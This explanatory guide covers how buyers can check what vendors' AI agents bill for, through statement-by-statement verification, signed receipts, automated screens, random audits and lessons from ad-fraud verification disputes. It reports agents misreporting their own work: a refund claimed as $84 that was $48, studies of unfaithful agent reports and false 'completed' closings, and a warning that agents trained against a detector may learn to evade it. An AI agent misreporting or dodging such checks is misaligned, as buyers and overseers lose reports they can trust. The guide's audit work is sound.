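### Turning a report into statements that can be checked

An agent's report usually combines several claims, and a reader who finds one true may accept the rest. The buyer can separate the claims as follows.

1. Split the report into statements that could each be true or false on their own.
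2. Add anything the contract requires that the report does not mention.
3. For each statement, choose a record that could contradict it, as far from the vendor's control as possible.
4. Look up that record with the buyer's own login. Screenshots, links and files from the agent are part of the claim, so they cannot confirm it.
5. Mark the statement as supported, contradicted or unverified. A missing entry contradicts a statement only if the record ought to be complete.
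6. Search in the other direction, from the records to the claims. This finds actions that the agent did not report, and refunds that the vendor has billed twice.

Suppose a retailer pays a vendor for each valid refund request that the vendor's AI agent completes for the right amount. The agent reports, "I confirmed that order 4187 qualified for a refund, returned $84 to the customer's card and emailed a confirmation. The issue is resolved." The retailer might find the following.

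| Statement | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The order qualified for a refund | The retailer's order system: $84 order, returned undamaged within the 30-day limit | Supported |
| The agent returned $84 to the card | The payment provider: completed refund of $48 | Contradicted |
| The agent emailed a confirmation | The retailer's mail server: email delivered, stating $84 | Supported, but the email is wrong |
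| There was only one refund (required by the contract, not in the report) | The payment provider: no other refund on this order | Supported |
| The issue is resolved | The customer: no reply yet | Unverified |

The retailer should not pay the vendor for this refund, and it still owes the customer $36. A check that only confirmed a refund existed would have approved the claim. The vendor's log can now help find the cause, though the claim is false either way. If the agent requested a refund of $48, it misreported its own work. If it requested $84, something went wrong between the vendor and the payment provider.

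If the provider had listed the refund as pending, the retailer would have needed to check again a few days later, because a pending refund can still fail.

Much of this comparison requires no judgement. The retailer can download its list of refunds every night and have a short program check each claim against it by order number and amount. Checking reports automatically against transcripts is a different task and has its own errors. Other work needs a little more planning. A company that wants an agent to review a set of files can keep them on its own server, which will log each file the agent opens. The log would be useless if the agent could download the whole folder at once.

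If an agent only answers questions, the customer's word may be the only independent record.

### Signed authorisations and receipts

Payment companies have started to use signatures for purchases that AI agents make for shoppers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, relies on signed documents called mandates. A shopper who is present approves a cart mandate, a list of the items and price that the merchant has also signed. To have the agent buy something later, the shopper signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part. If the shopper later disputes the purchase, the parties can compare it with what the shopper approved.

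Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, deals mainly with identity. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature to see whether Visa has approved the agent. Like ads.txt, this helps a company recognise an authorised party, but an authorised agent can still make a mistake.

A buyer of agent work could combine the two ideas. In the refund example, the retailer's order system would sign an authorisation for one refund of $84 on order 4187. The refund service would reject any other amount, so it would have blocked the $48 refund. After issuing the correct refund, the service would return a signed receipt with the authorisation number, amount, time and result. The vendor would attach this receipt to its bill, and the retailer's software could check it in a fraction of a second.

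The advertising systems suggest how to design such receipts. The signature should cover every field that affects the price, unlike Apple's, which leaves out the conversion value. Each receipt needs a unique number so that it counts only once. The buyer must also refuse claims without a valid receipt, or a dishonest vendor will omit the receipt.

The value of a signed receipt also depends on who holds the signing key. Receipts the vendor signs itself are no better than the vendor's log, except that the vendor cannot quietly change them after handing them over. Shared secrets can cause the same problem. For example, the payment company Stripe signs the notifications it sends to merchants with a secret that the merchant also has. A merchant that lets its vendor run the software that receives these notifications gives the vendor the secret it needs to forge them.

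A signature shows who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the work was good. If the retailer's system authorised a refund for a customer who had no right to one, the authorisation and the receipt would both be valid. Signatures also don't reveal missing records. A vendor could hand over the receipts for its successes and withhold those for duplicate refunds, unless the service numbers receipts consecutively or sends copies straight to the buyer.

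### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

Logs of agent work contain a lot of personal data. A support transcript may include a customer's address, health problems or complaints about a family member. European data protection law lets companies hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. The refund check needs only the order number, amount, time and status.

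If a buyer might later need a transcript as evidence but doesn't want to store it, the buyer can keep a hash, a short code calculated from the text, while the vendor keeps the transcript. In a dispute, the buyer recalculates the hash from the vendor's copy, and it will be different if the text has changed. The buyer has to receive the transcript, or get the hash from another trusted source, soon after the conversation. The hash can't restore a transcript that the vendor has deleted.

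Protecting privacy can make checking harder. One of Apple's sample records gives the conversion value as 63, while another gives it only as "high". Exchanges can mark a seller's name as confidential in sellers.json, so an advertiser sees an account number but not who owns it. A vendor may also have good reasons to withhold complete logs, which can contain other customers' data or its own trade secrets. The buyer can usually work with just the few fields its checks require.

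Uber's experience suggests that a buyer can start checking logs before it can process all of them. In WYTLABS's *How Uber’s Advertising Team Combated Ad Fraud Amid Period of Protest*, Frisch recalls that the company was "not set up to ingest the click logs" from its measurement partners, so it spot-checked a subset and still found apps with more clicks than monthly users.

Agent work usually involves far fewer events than advertising. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 claims a month and keeps two kilobytes of key facts about each. A year of records takes 240 megabytes. Full logs at one megabyte per claim would take 120 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store. Storage is a smaller concern than the staff time needed to connect the systems and the damage if somebody steals the logs. It therefore makes sense to keep the key facts about every claim for as long as either side can dispute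 the bill, and to delete full logs sooner unless a dispute is under way.

The buyer should also keep dated copies of its own instructions. Uber complained that networks had placed its ads on prohibited sites. YouAppi replied that Uber had not sent a list of those sites until August 2016, more than a year and a half into a two-year campaign.

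## Screening claims and auditing a random sample

Even a buyer with good records can rarely afford to have a person check every claim against them. Instead, it can screen every claim automatically to pick out suspicious ones, and have people audit a random sample to estimate how many false claims the bill contains. Ad measurement firms rely mainly on screening because they handle so many events. In late 2024 DoubleVerify detected more than 2 billion ad requests a month from the more easily recognised kinds of non-human traffic alone, according to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*.

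### How measurement firms filter traffic

The Media Rating Council sorts invalid traffic by how hard it is to recognise. A firm can find general invalid traffic with lists and fixed rules. It compares each visitor with an industry list of known bots and with lists of data centres where no human traffic should originate, and it discards ads shown in a frame one pixel wide. Finding sophisticated invalid traffic requires analysing behaviour or combining several sources of evidence. Examples are hijacked home computers, organised groups of people who click for money, and cookie planting, which eBay's affiliates used. Methbot ran on rented servers, and Zhukov registered their addresses as home connections, presumably because a list of data centres could otherwise have caught them.

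Every accredited firm must remove general invalid traffic. Detecting the sophisticated kind is optional, but a firm that wants accreditation for it must cover every applicable category. The boundary between the two kinds moves over time. Investigators may need months of analysis to discover a new kind of bot, but once they add it to a shared list, every firm can filter it easily.

Claims about agent work can be divided the same way. A fixed rule can catch two bills for one order number, a refund that the payment provider has no record of, or a conversation marked resolved in which the customer never wrote anything. Suspicious patterns take analysis to find, such as several hundred conversations with near-identical wording from new accounts, or a resolution rate that jumps in the last days of each billing period. Fixed rules should come first, since they cost almost nothing to run and leave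 the vendor little to dispute. A suspicious pattern justifies only a closer look, because an honest vendor can also have an unusual week.

### Why firms remove events afterwards

A measurement firm can help stop an ad from reaching a bot, or it can let the ad run and leave it out of the count. In 2025, in reply to criticism from the analytics firm Adalytics, the Media Rating Council restated that it requires accredited firms to filter bot traffic out of the count afterward. It does not require blocking and warns against using it carelessly.

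Blocking shows fraudsters what the firm can detect. If a fraudster runs two versions of a bot and only one receives ads, the fraudster knows which version to keep. The fraudsters Naumann described learned this way, because they got near-immediate confirmation when a fake install counted. Blocking also hides the problem from the advertiser, because blocked events never appear in the reports that would show which websites attract the most bots.

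The Media Rating Council's standard lets firms remove sophisticated invalid traffic well after they detect it. Firms have up to 14 days after a campaign ends to make some of these corrections, and they may report the removals as one total for the campaign. A firm can identify a bot before the ad runs, let the ad run anyway and quietly leave that impression out of the count. Blocking the ad instead saves the advertiser's budget and keeps money from fraudsters. The council considers blocking and later removal particularly effective together.

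A buyer of agent work faces the same choice. If its system rejects a false claim within seconds, the vendor can reword and resubmit it until it passes. If the buyer instead records every claim, privately marks the doubtful ones and deducts the false ones in a single statement after the month ends, the vendor will find it much harder to work out which rule caught which claim.

This delay should apply only to payment. A buyer that discovers a missing refund should issue it at once, even if that reveals something about its checks. The buyer should also keep controls that prevent harmful actions, such as a refund service that rejects incorrect amounts.

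### What the vendor is entitled to know

Secrecy is harder to justify in agent work than in advertising. A blocked bot usually belongs to a stranger to the measurement firm, but an agent's vendor is a known company that may be honest. If the vendor doesn't know that its agent overclaims, it needs examples to fix the problem.

Under the Media Rating Council's standard, publishers can challenge the removal of their traffic. The measurement firm has to respond, but it need not reveal details that would help someone defeat its methods. A firm that withholds details must have evidence of that risk for its auditors, and the standard encourages it to let the publisher inspect the results in person. The standard suggests settling formal disputes within 30 days. If the parties still disagree, they can take the matter to the council, whose involvement is voluntary and not binding.

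A buyer can resolve much of this tension by separating its reason for suspecting a claim from its reason for rejecting it. For example, a screen may flag a refund claim because the agent ended the conversation unusually fast, and a reviewer may then reject it because the payment provider lists no refund for that order. The vendor should receive the order number, the provider's record and the contract clause that the claim fails to meet, but it does not need to know about the timing rule. If the timing rule is the buyer's only evidence, the buyer should pay, because it has not shown that the claim is false.

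### When automated customers are genuine

Ad measurement has generally treated non-human traffic as invalid. That rule works less well now that people send AI agents to read and shop for them. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agent traffic on websites protected by the security company HUMAN was 2.6 times as high in October 2026 as in September. Most of these agents were doing research. About 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout, although the number of checkout requests roughly doubled in a month.

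Agents still account for a small share of traffic. Rijo's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026) reports that they made 1.25% of requests to customers of DataDome, another security company, in the year to June 2026, compared with 15.42% for malicious bots. The article also warns that a visitor identifying itself as ChatGPT may not be ChatGPT.

Advertisers can overreact to automated visits. Digiday describes a mid-sized advertiser that stopped all its spending with the online publisher Salon after the measurement firm Integral Ad Science reported an increase in invalid traffic there. The increase came from AI assistants reading pages for their users. Integral counts these visits as general invalid traffic, not fraud, and an advertiser can reasonably refuse to pay for showing ads to software. But Salon still had plenty of human readers, so the advertiser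 could have kept buying ads there and refused to pay only for the automated visits.

The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists ad exposure through agents acting for a human as a grey area. The council plans to publish the first part of its AI standards for comment in early 2027, according to *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026). The planned topics include invalid traffic.

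A buyer of agent work can settle the question more easily. If a customer sends an AI assistant to request a refund and the vendor's agent handles the request correctly, the agent has done real work. But a vendor could also invent customers and have bots play them. Both conversations are entirely automated, so the buyer should check whether the request concerns a real order and whether the account holder authorised it.

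### FaithDetector

A language model can help screen the parts of a claim that have no simple record to look up. Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful statements in 37% of the programming reports they checked, presented a detector called FaithDetector in November 2026. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an agent's complete report and the log of the work before it. It picks out the statements that the log can support or contradict, looks for evidence, and labels each statement faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt and a reason. The researchers' catalogue of common errors guides the checks. The detector is not given anything that happened after the report, because a user's complaint would reveal the answer.

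The researchers tested it on 2,356 statements from 409 real reports, which they had labelled themselves. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same reports and logs and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful statements that it flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
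| Faithful statements that it did not flag | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful statements, so a detector cannot score well just by passing everything. Both methods used the same model, so the large difference in recall must come from the task setup, though the researchers did not test which part of it mattered.

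In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when users had to press a button to load more. FaithDetector caught this error and the baseline did not. In another case, an agent reported that an installation had created a file. The researchers accepted this claim because the log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded. FaithDetector raised a false alarm because nobody had checked afterwards that the file was there.

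These results come from public programming projects, and the researchers warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's results. They also left out statements they could not confirm or refute using the log. FaithDetector relies on the log, so it would not detect that a vendor had falsified it.

A buyer would also have to adapt it, because the buyer pays under a contract for billable events, not for each statement in a report. The reports in the test averaged about six statements. If false alarms were independent, a faithful report of six statements would have a 13% chance of being flagged at least once. A buyer should therefore act only on flags for statements that affect payment. It also should not give the vendor access to its detector, since the researchers note that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach the agent to evade detection.

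### Why confident wording can fool a model

A model that judges whether an agent succeeded may rely too much on how the agent describes its work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which a program had checked the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of these failures the agent ended by saying it had completed the action.

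Advani asked five models to judge a sample of the conversations, with several versions of the instructions, and measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%, and no combination of model and instructions did better than 65%, even when the judge received the correct specification of the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when a conversation contained phrases such as "has been processed", whether or not the action had happened. An agent that mistakenly reports issuing a refund will use these phrases just as a successful one does.

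The problem persisted in a second test, where agents left no closing message and the best judge scored 54%. Judges in that test tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing.

Advani got better results by training much simpler programs on word frequencies in labelled conversations, and the measure rose to 83%. For the same number of flags, these programs found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge did. But they need examples of known failures from similar work, and a vendor could weaken them by changing its agent's phrasing.

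The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. FaithDetector shows that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, can do well if it has to compare each statement with evidence, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A newer model alone does not remove the problem, since the baseline in the same test also used GPT-6 Astra and missed 40% of unfaithful statements.

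A low number of flags is weak evidence that a vendor is reliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that judged AI agents handling real transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one dataset it reported no defects. Without human checks, that result puts no limit on the true defect rate.

### When most flags fall on true claims

A screen that classifies most claims correctly can still produce mostly false alarms when few claims are false. Suppose a vendor bills for 10,000 claims, of which 500 (5%) are false. The buyer's screen flags 90% of false claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of true ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 450 false claims and 475 of the 9,500 true ones, so more than half of its 925 flags are false alarms.

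| False claims among 10,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 15% |

As a vendor becomes more honest, a larger share of the screen's flags falls on honest work. When bad work is very rare, even a very accurate screen has this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a screen that wrongly flags only one good item in a thousand. If one item in a thousand is bad, about half of the screen's flags are wrong.

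FaithDetector's precision also depends on how common unfaithful statements are. Its published figures imply that about a fifth of the statements in the test were unfaithful. If only 5% had been, about 67% of its flags would have been correct instead of 91%, and if only 1% had been, 28% would have been correct. A buyer that reads about a detector's precision should ask how common false claims were in the test.

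If a buyer refused to pay for all 925 flagged claims at $0.99 each, it would withhold $916, including $470 for work that met the contract. Reviewing the claims first is fairer but may cost more than it recovers. If a review takes five minutes and the reviewer costs $36 an hour, checking all the flagged claims costs $2,775 and recovers $446. If each claim were for $50, the same reviews would recover $22,500.

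A buyer that knows a screen's error rates can estimate the true share of false claims without reviewing the flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If *f* is the share of claims flagged, *r* the sensitivity and *s* the specificity, the true share is

(*f* + *s* − 1)/(*r* + *s* − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 5%. To measure *r* and *s*, the buyer needs people to label some claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a range that reflects the uncertainty in both these labels and the flags.

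Small errors in *s* change the estimate a lot. If the true specificity is 95%, a buyer who believes it is 93% will estimate that 2.7% of claims are false, while one who believes it is 97% will estimate 7.2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a data set where the specificity was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula is useful for tracking changes from month to month, but it is a poor basis for a refund.

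### Drawing an audit sample

A random audit measures the share of false claims directly, but only if the vendor cannot influence which claims the reviewers see. The vendor should first submit its final list of claims with the supporting evidence, and should then be unable to withdraw a claim or add to a log. Otherwise it could withdraw the false claims that turned up in the sample.

The buyer then draws the sample with random numbers that neither side can choose, such as those based on a public lottery held after the list closes. The Media Rating Council discourages checking every *n*th event, because this is not random and others can easily discover the pattern. If a buyer checked every 33rd claim, a vendor that worked out the starting point would know which 97% of its claims would not be checked.

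Reviewers should not know which claims the screen flagged. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labellers the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this makes them more likely to agree with it. Reviewers who follow the screen will approve the false claims it missed, and the audit will make both the vendor and the screen look better than they are. A blind audit also tests the screen at no extra cost, because the buyer can later count how many of the false claims in the sample the screen flagged.

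The buyer needs to test the reviewers as well. The Media Rating Council requires firms to assess their human reviewers regularly and recommends retraining the weaker ones. The buyer can test reviewers by planting cases with known answers, as Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files their agents reviewed. For example, it can copy a genuine claim and change one fact, such as the amount of a refund. It should also plant true claims to find out how often reviewers reject honest work.

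If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted false claims, their measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If they catch 90 of 100 over several audits, the range narrows to 82% to 95%. Planted claims must not count toward the vendor's error rate or bill. The council similarly lets measurement firms buy suspicious traffic for tests if they remove all of it from billable counts.

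Some sampled claims will lack the evidence needed to decide whether they are true. Under the council's standard, a firm that can assess only 85 of 100 ad impressions must report the other 15 as unknown. Suppose an audit of 300 claims finds 15 false and leaves 20 undecided. The error rate is 5.4% if the buyer excludes the undecided claims and 11.7% if it counts them all as false.

When a record is missing, it is fairer to count the claim as false if the vendor had agreed to keep that record, and to leave the claim out if privacy rules or the buyer's own systems caused the gap. Leaving out all claims with missing records would reward vendors for losing their logs. That danger is real, since a court found reason to punish Phunware for destroying evidence. Counting all of these claims as false would punish vendors for gaps they did not cause.

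### How much a sample can show

If reviewers find 15 false claims in a sample of 300, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of false claims in the sample and *n* is the number of claims in it. Here the margin is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. (About 95% of samples give a range that contains the true rate.)

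If a buyer checks a random sample of 300 claims and finds none false, it can be fairly confident that the rate of false claims is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If 1% of all claims were false, a sample of that size would contain none of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that the buyer's reviewers would have recognised a false claim.

| Claims audited | Margin if 5% of the sample is false | Likely upper limit if none is false |
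|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 3% |
| 300 | 2.5 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.8 points | 0.1% |

The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of claims billed, as long as the sample is a small part of them. A sample of 300 is almost as informative about a million claims as about 10,000. Large buyers can therefore audit much more cheaply per claim, and small buyers can save money by auditing a whole quarter's claims at once.

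A random sample can miss a short burst of errors. Suppose a software fault produces 50 false claims in one afternoon, out of 10,000 claims that month. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of the false ones. A screen for sudden changes is more likely to find the fault.

### Applying the error rate to the whole bill

If a buyer reclaims money only for the false claims in its sample, auditing barely deters a vendor. When the buyer audits 300 of 10,000 claims, each false claim has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the vendor expects to lose about 3 cents on a false 99-cent claim. The buyer can instead extrapolate, applying the sample's error rate to the whole bill. If 5% of the sample is false, the vendor refunds 5% of the $9,900 bill, or $495.

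Extrapolation makes each false claim cost the vendor its full price on average. Let *N* be the number of claims on the bill, *n* the number audited and *v* the price. A given false claim has a probability of *n*/*N* of being in the sample. If it is, and the reviewers recognise it, it raises the refund by *v* × *N*/*n*. The expected loss is therefore

(*n*/*N*) × (*v* × *N*/*n*) = *v*

In the example, each false claim has a 3% chance of being sampled and costs the vendor $33 if it is, for an average of 99 cents per false claim. Changing the sampling rate doesn't change this average. With 30 audits instead of 300, a false claim has only a 0.3% chance of being sampled, but would cost $330 if it were.

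The smaller audit would be much less fair, though. If 5% of claims were false, a sample of 30 would contain no false claims 21% of the time, and the vendor would repay nothing. At other times the vendor would repay far too much. A larger sample makes each refund more accurate but doesn't change the average refund.

A full refund removes the vendor's gain but gives it little reason to stop. A vendor that spends one cent on each false claim would lose only that cent on average. If the reviewers find only 90% of the false claims in the sample, the expected refund falls to 89 cents and the vendor gains about 9 cents per false claim. The buyer therefore needs to add a penalty. If the vendor must also pay half the price with each refund, it expects to lose about 36 cents per false claim, even with these reviewers. The penalty has to cover honest mistakes too, because refunds alone give a vendor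 no reason to fix an agent that overclaims.

### Disputes over extrapolation

The vendor has good reason to dispute every finding, because each false claim in the sample of 300 costs it $33. Overturning three of the 15 would reduce the refund from $495 to $396. A second reviewer should check each finding before the buyer applies it to the rest of the bill. The buyer can also show the vendor all the evidence from the sample, including the claims that passed. The buyer picked these claims at random, so disclosing them does not reveal how its screen works.

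The vendor may object that the sample was unlucky, since the true error rate could be 2.5% instead of 5%. The buyer can respond by calculating the refund from the low end of the range. With a one-sided 95% limit, 15 false claims in 300 support a rate of at least 2.9%, which reduces the refund to about $290. The vendor then keeps about 41% of what it earned from false claims, so a higher penalty is needed to deter them. The buyer can recover more by auditing more claims. With 60 false claims in 1,200, the low end rises to almost 4%.

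Using the low end makes the most sense for a single audit with a lot of money at stake. In a long contract, the errors in monthly estimates tend to cancel out. After a year of monthly samples of 300, the margin on the average rate is about 0.7 points, so both sides can reasonably accept the middle estimate each month.

The buyer can extrapolate only to the group of claims from which it drew the sample. The most serious mistake would be to apply the rate of false claims among flagged claims to the whole bill. In the earlier example, 49% of flagged claims were false, so the buyer would demand refunds for almost 4,900 claims when only 500 were false. The buyer must also deduct from the extrapolated amount any refunds it has already received for false claims that its screen found.

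Different kinds of work need separate samples. Suppose a vendor bills for 9,000 resolutions at $0.99 each and 1,000 sales leads at $9.99 each. The leads make up more than half of the bill, but a random sample of 300 claims would include only about 30 leads. If three of those were false, the true false-claim rate for leads could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20%. The buyer should audit the leads separately and not apply their error rate to the resolutions.

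Reviewers' mistakes can also cost an honest vendor money. If they wrongly reject 1% of true claims, the vendor would lose about $99 of a $9,900 monthly bill. The buyer can use the planted true claims to estimate this error and subtract it.

The Media Rating Council generally treats discrepancies of up to 5% as immaterial. A buyer should not apply this rule to refunds, because a vendor could then add up to 5% of false claims without repaying anything, but could reasonably use such a threshold for penalties. In a sample of 300, a vendor with a true error rate of 2% would show 5% or more in only about 0.1% of audits. At a true rate of 4%, this rises to about 22%, so a vendor that wants to avoid penalties has to keep its error rate well below the threshold.

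## Choosing a verifier and deciding who pays it

The verifier runs the screen and reads the audit sample. It may be the vendor, the buyer's own staff, an outside firm or another AI model. Advertisers mostly hire outside firms, whose performance has been publicly disputed since March 2025.

### Bots that announced themselves

Some clients of Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising data for brands, paid millions of dollars a year for "bot avoidance", a service meant to keep their ads away from bots. Their logs and invoices suggested that ad companies still billed them for ads shown to programs that openly identified themselves as bots. Some brands' ads reportedly reached a bot that belonged to the verification company they were paying.

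Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* looked for the same problem in three collections of web visits made entirely by bots. The collections held more than a petabyte of data, covering over two million websites and more than seven years. The first came from HTTP Archive's bot, which declares itself and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. The second came from an undeclared bot that URLScan.io uses to scan web pages for security threats. Adalytics did not name the third bot. None of the three was meant to commit fraud.

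Ads from thousands of brands had reached these bots. The code in some US Navy ads mentioned a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. Adalytics could also read the labels from a tool sold to publishers by Integral Ad Science (IAS), DoubleVerify's main rival. The tool labelled declared bots as human 17% of the time and undeclared ones 77% of the time. A correct label did not always stop an ad from being served. In February 2023 the tool recognised URLScan's bot on a quilting blog, but the bot still received an ad for the Grand Ole Opry, whose code mentioned a charge for an IAS fraud product.

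Adalytics cautions in its report that several companies handle each ad, so one may recognise a bot while another serves the ad anyway. It makes no claim about who was at fault or how many ads were affected.

AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* reports what more than a dozen people in the industry, most of them anonymous, said about the findings. Some suspected that ad exchanges had not passed on the text bots use to identify themselves. Others thought verifiers were letting known bots through in order to study them. A former IAS employee had seen the company run bot detection on only half of its traffic, although the Media Rating Council says none of the bot-detection services it accredits use sampling. A specialist in bot detection thought neither sampling nor studying the bots could explain more than three years of misses.

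### What DoubleVerify and the Media Rating Council replied

DoubleVerify (2025) replied that the report ignored the second stage of filtering, in which DoubleVerify can recognise bots that got past the check before purchase and remove their views from the billable count. It reviewed the report's 115 examples, found no sign of its own measurement in 62 of them, and said it had detected every "eligible" impression, which a footnote defines as one for which it still held the full data. The claim therefore covers at most 53 examples and relies on DoubleVerify's own records.

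DoubleVerify also objected that more than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, whose chief executive confirmed that the scanner does not declare itself as a bot. The objection is fair, since the report was presented as the largest analysis of declared bot traffic. But it does less to defend DoubleVerify's product, which is supposed to catch undeclared bots too, though the company says it blocks URLScan in most cases.

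DoubleVerify estimates that easily recognised bots that slip past the first check account for less than 0.3% of impressions. An advertiser that spends $10 million would lose at most about $30,000 to them, even without refunds.

The Media Rating Council stressed that DoubleVerify and HUMAN, another verifier named in the report, supply lists and classifications but do not decide whether an ad is served. The platforms that buy and sell ad space choose how to use that information, so an ad that reaches a bot does not prove that detection failed. The council added that platforms and publishers could apply the lists of known bots themselves, with little risk. Some publishers do this. When Adalytics set a browser to identify itself as HTTP Archive's bot, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal blocked it, but The Washington Post showed it an ad.

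### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025. On April 27, 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal court in Maryland allowed DoubleVerify's claims of false advertising, defamation, injurious falsehood and unfair competition to proceed. He dismissed its claim of interference with business relations but allowed the company to revise and refile it.

As Tushnet (2026) explains in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*, DoubleVerify's defamation claim against Adalytics is mostly about what Adalytics's report implied, since DoubleVerify did not allege that most of the statements were literally false. DoubleVerify argues that readers would conclude its customers regularly pay for bot views. The report's caveats did not protect Adalytics at this stage, because they did not specifically reject that conclusion. But the judge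 was sceptical of parts of the case. DoubleVerify had suggested that some ads in the report came from customers who had not switched on its pre-purchase check, but it did not allege that there were many such customers.

A judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the report was false. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*, DoubleVerify must still show that Adalytics published the report to promote its own products. Adalytics denies stating or implying that DoubleVerify's customers paid for specific bot views. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*, it called the suit an effort to shut down protected criticism. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether the report was true.

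Adalytics has commercial interests of its own. It sells a service that competes with DoubleVerify's, and in September 2026 it agreed to analyse ad space for BidSwitch, an exchange owned by the advertising company Criteo. *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026) reports that BidSwitch reviews the findings before the sellers on its exchange see them.

A buyer that suspects its verifier of missing false claims should first ask how the verifier classified each claim before and after payment. DoubleVerify and the Media Rating Council complained that Adalytics had not contacted them before publishing.

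### What advertisers were finally charged

Nobody has published how much advertisers paid for these views without getting a refund, which is the figure that would matter most to them. For a refund, the verifier has to recognise the bot and remove the view from its count, and then the company that sends the bill has to use that count. DoubleVerify's reply covers only the verifier's part. But advertisers pay platforms and publishers for the ads, and the Media Rating Council says it has no insight into billing.

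Google promises credit on its buying platform for invalid traffic found after an ad has run, according to *Explaining post-bid verification* (Rijo, 2026). But when DoubleVerify finds malicious bots, it notifies its customers, who then have to seek reimbursement from publishers. Refunds may also be incomplete. Jay Friedman, who runs the agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that verifiers will return their own fee but that this "doesn't pay you back for the media, data costs and everything else".

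Adalytics says that data from some advertisers suggests they were billed for bot views, but it gives no total. A shareholder lawsuit described in PPC Land's *doubleverify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims* makes the unproven allegation that DoubleVerify overbilled customers for such views. According to DoubleVerify (2026), investors dropped a separate class action in December 2025 but may file it again.

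An advertiser could settle the question for its own account by matching a random sample of bot views to the invoice and any later credits. Some advertisers cannot do this because they never receive sufficiently detailed logs.

### What accreditation covers

In the Media Rating Council's annual audits, independent accountants inspect a verifier's code, test its internal controls, analyse its data and run tests on its live systems. An outsider such as Adalytics cannot do any of this, so accreditation is real evidence that a verifier applies the required lists to the traffic it counts.

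However, accreditation covers particular products, not whole companies. When the dispute began, IAS was accredited for removing bots after the event, but not for detecting them before purchase or for the publisher tool whose labels Adalytics had read. The error rates of 17% and 77% therefore describe an unaccredited product. An advertiser that saw the council's name next to the company's might not have realized that only some of IAS's products were accredited. The audits also leave out billing and the decisions of buying platforms, and the council had not tested each of Adalytics' examples.

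A product can also measure exactly what its accreditation requires and still miss what the buyer cares about. Rijo reports a July 2026 analysis by two trade bodies and a partner firm, which found that AI-generated ad space rated as premium on standard measures more than 70% of the time. The AI-generated space had less invalid traffic than ordinary space (0.05% against 0.32%) and cost more ($7.08 against $6.15 per thousand impressions).

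Vendors of AI agents can already obtain several kinds of assurance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a company's controls. The report must cover security and may also cover "processing integrity", which includes whether a system processes data completely and accurately. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025, adds regular technical tests for problems such as invented answers and unreliable use of tools. A vendor could have all three and still bill for customers who gave up. The buyer should ask which product and version the assessor examined, and whether the assessor checked the count used for billing. A SOC 2 report that covers processing integrity for the billing system would probably come closest to checking that count.

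### How ad verifiers earn their money

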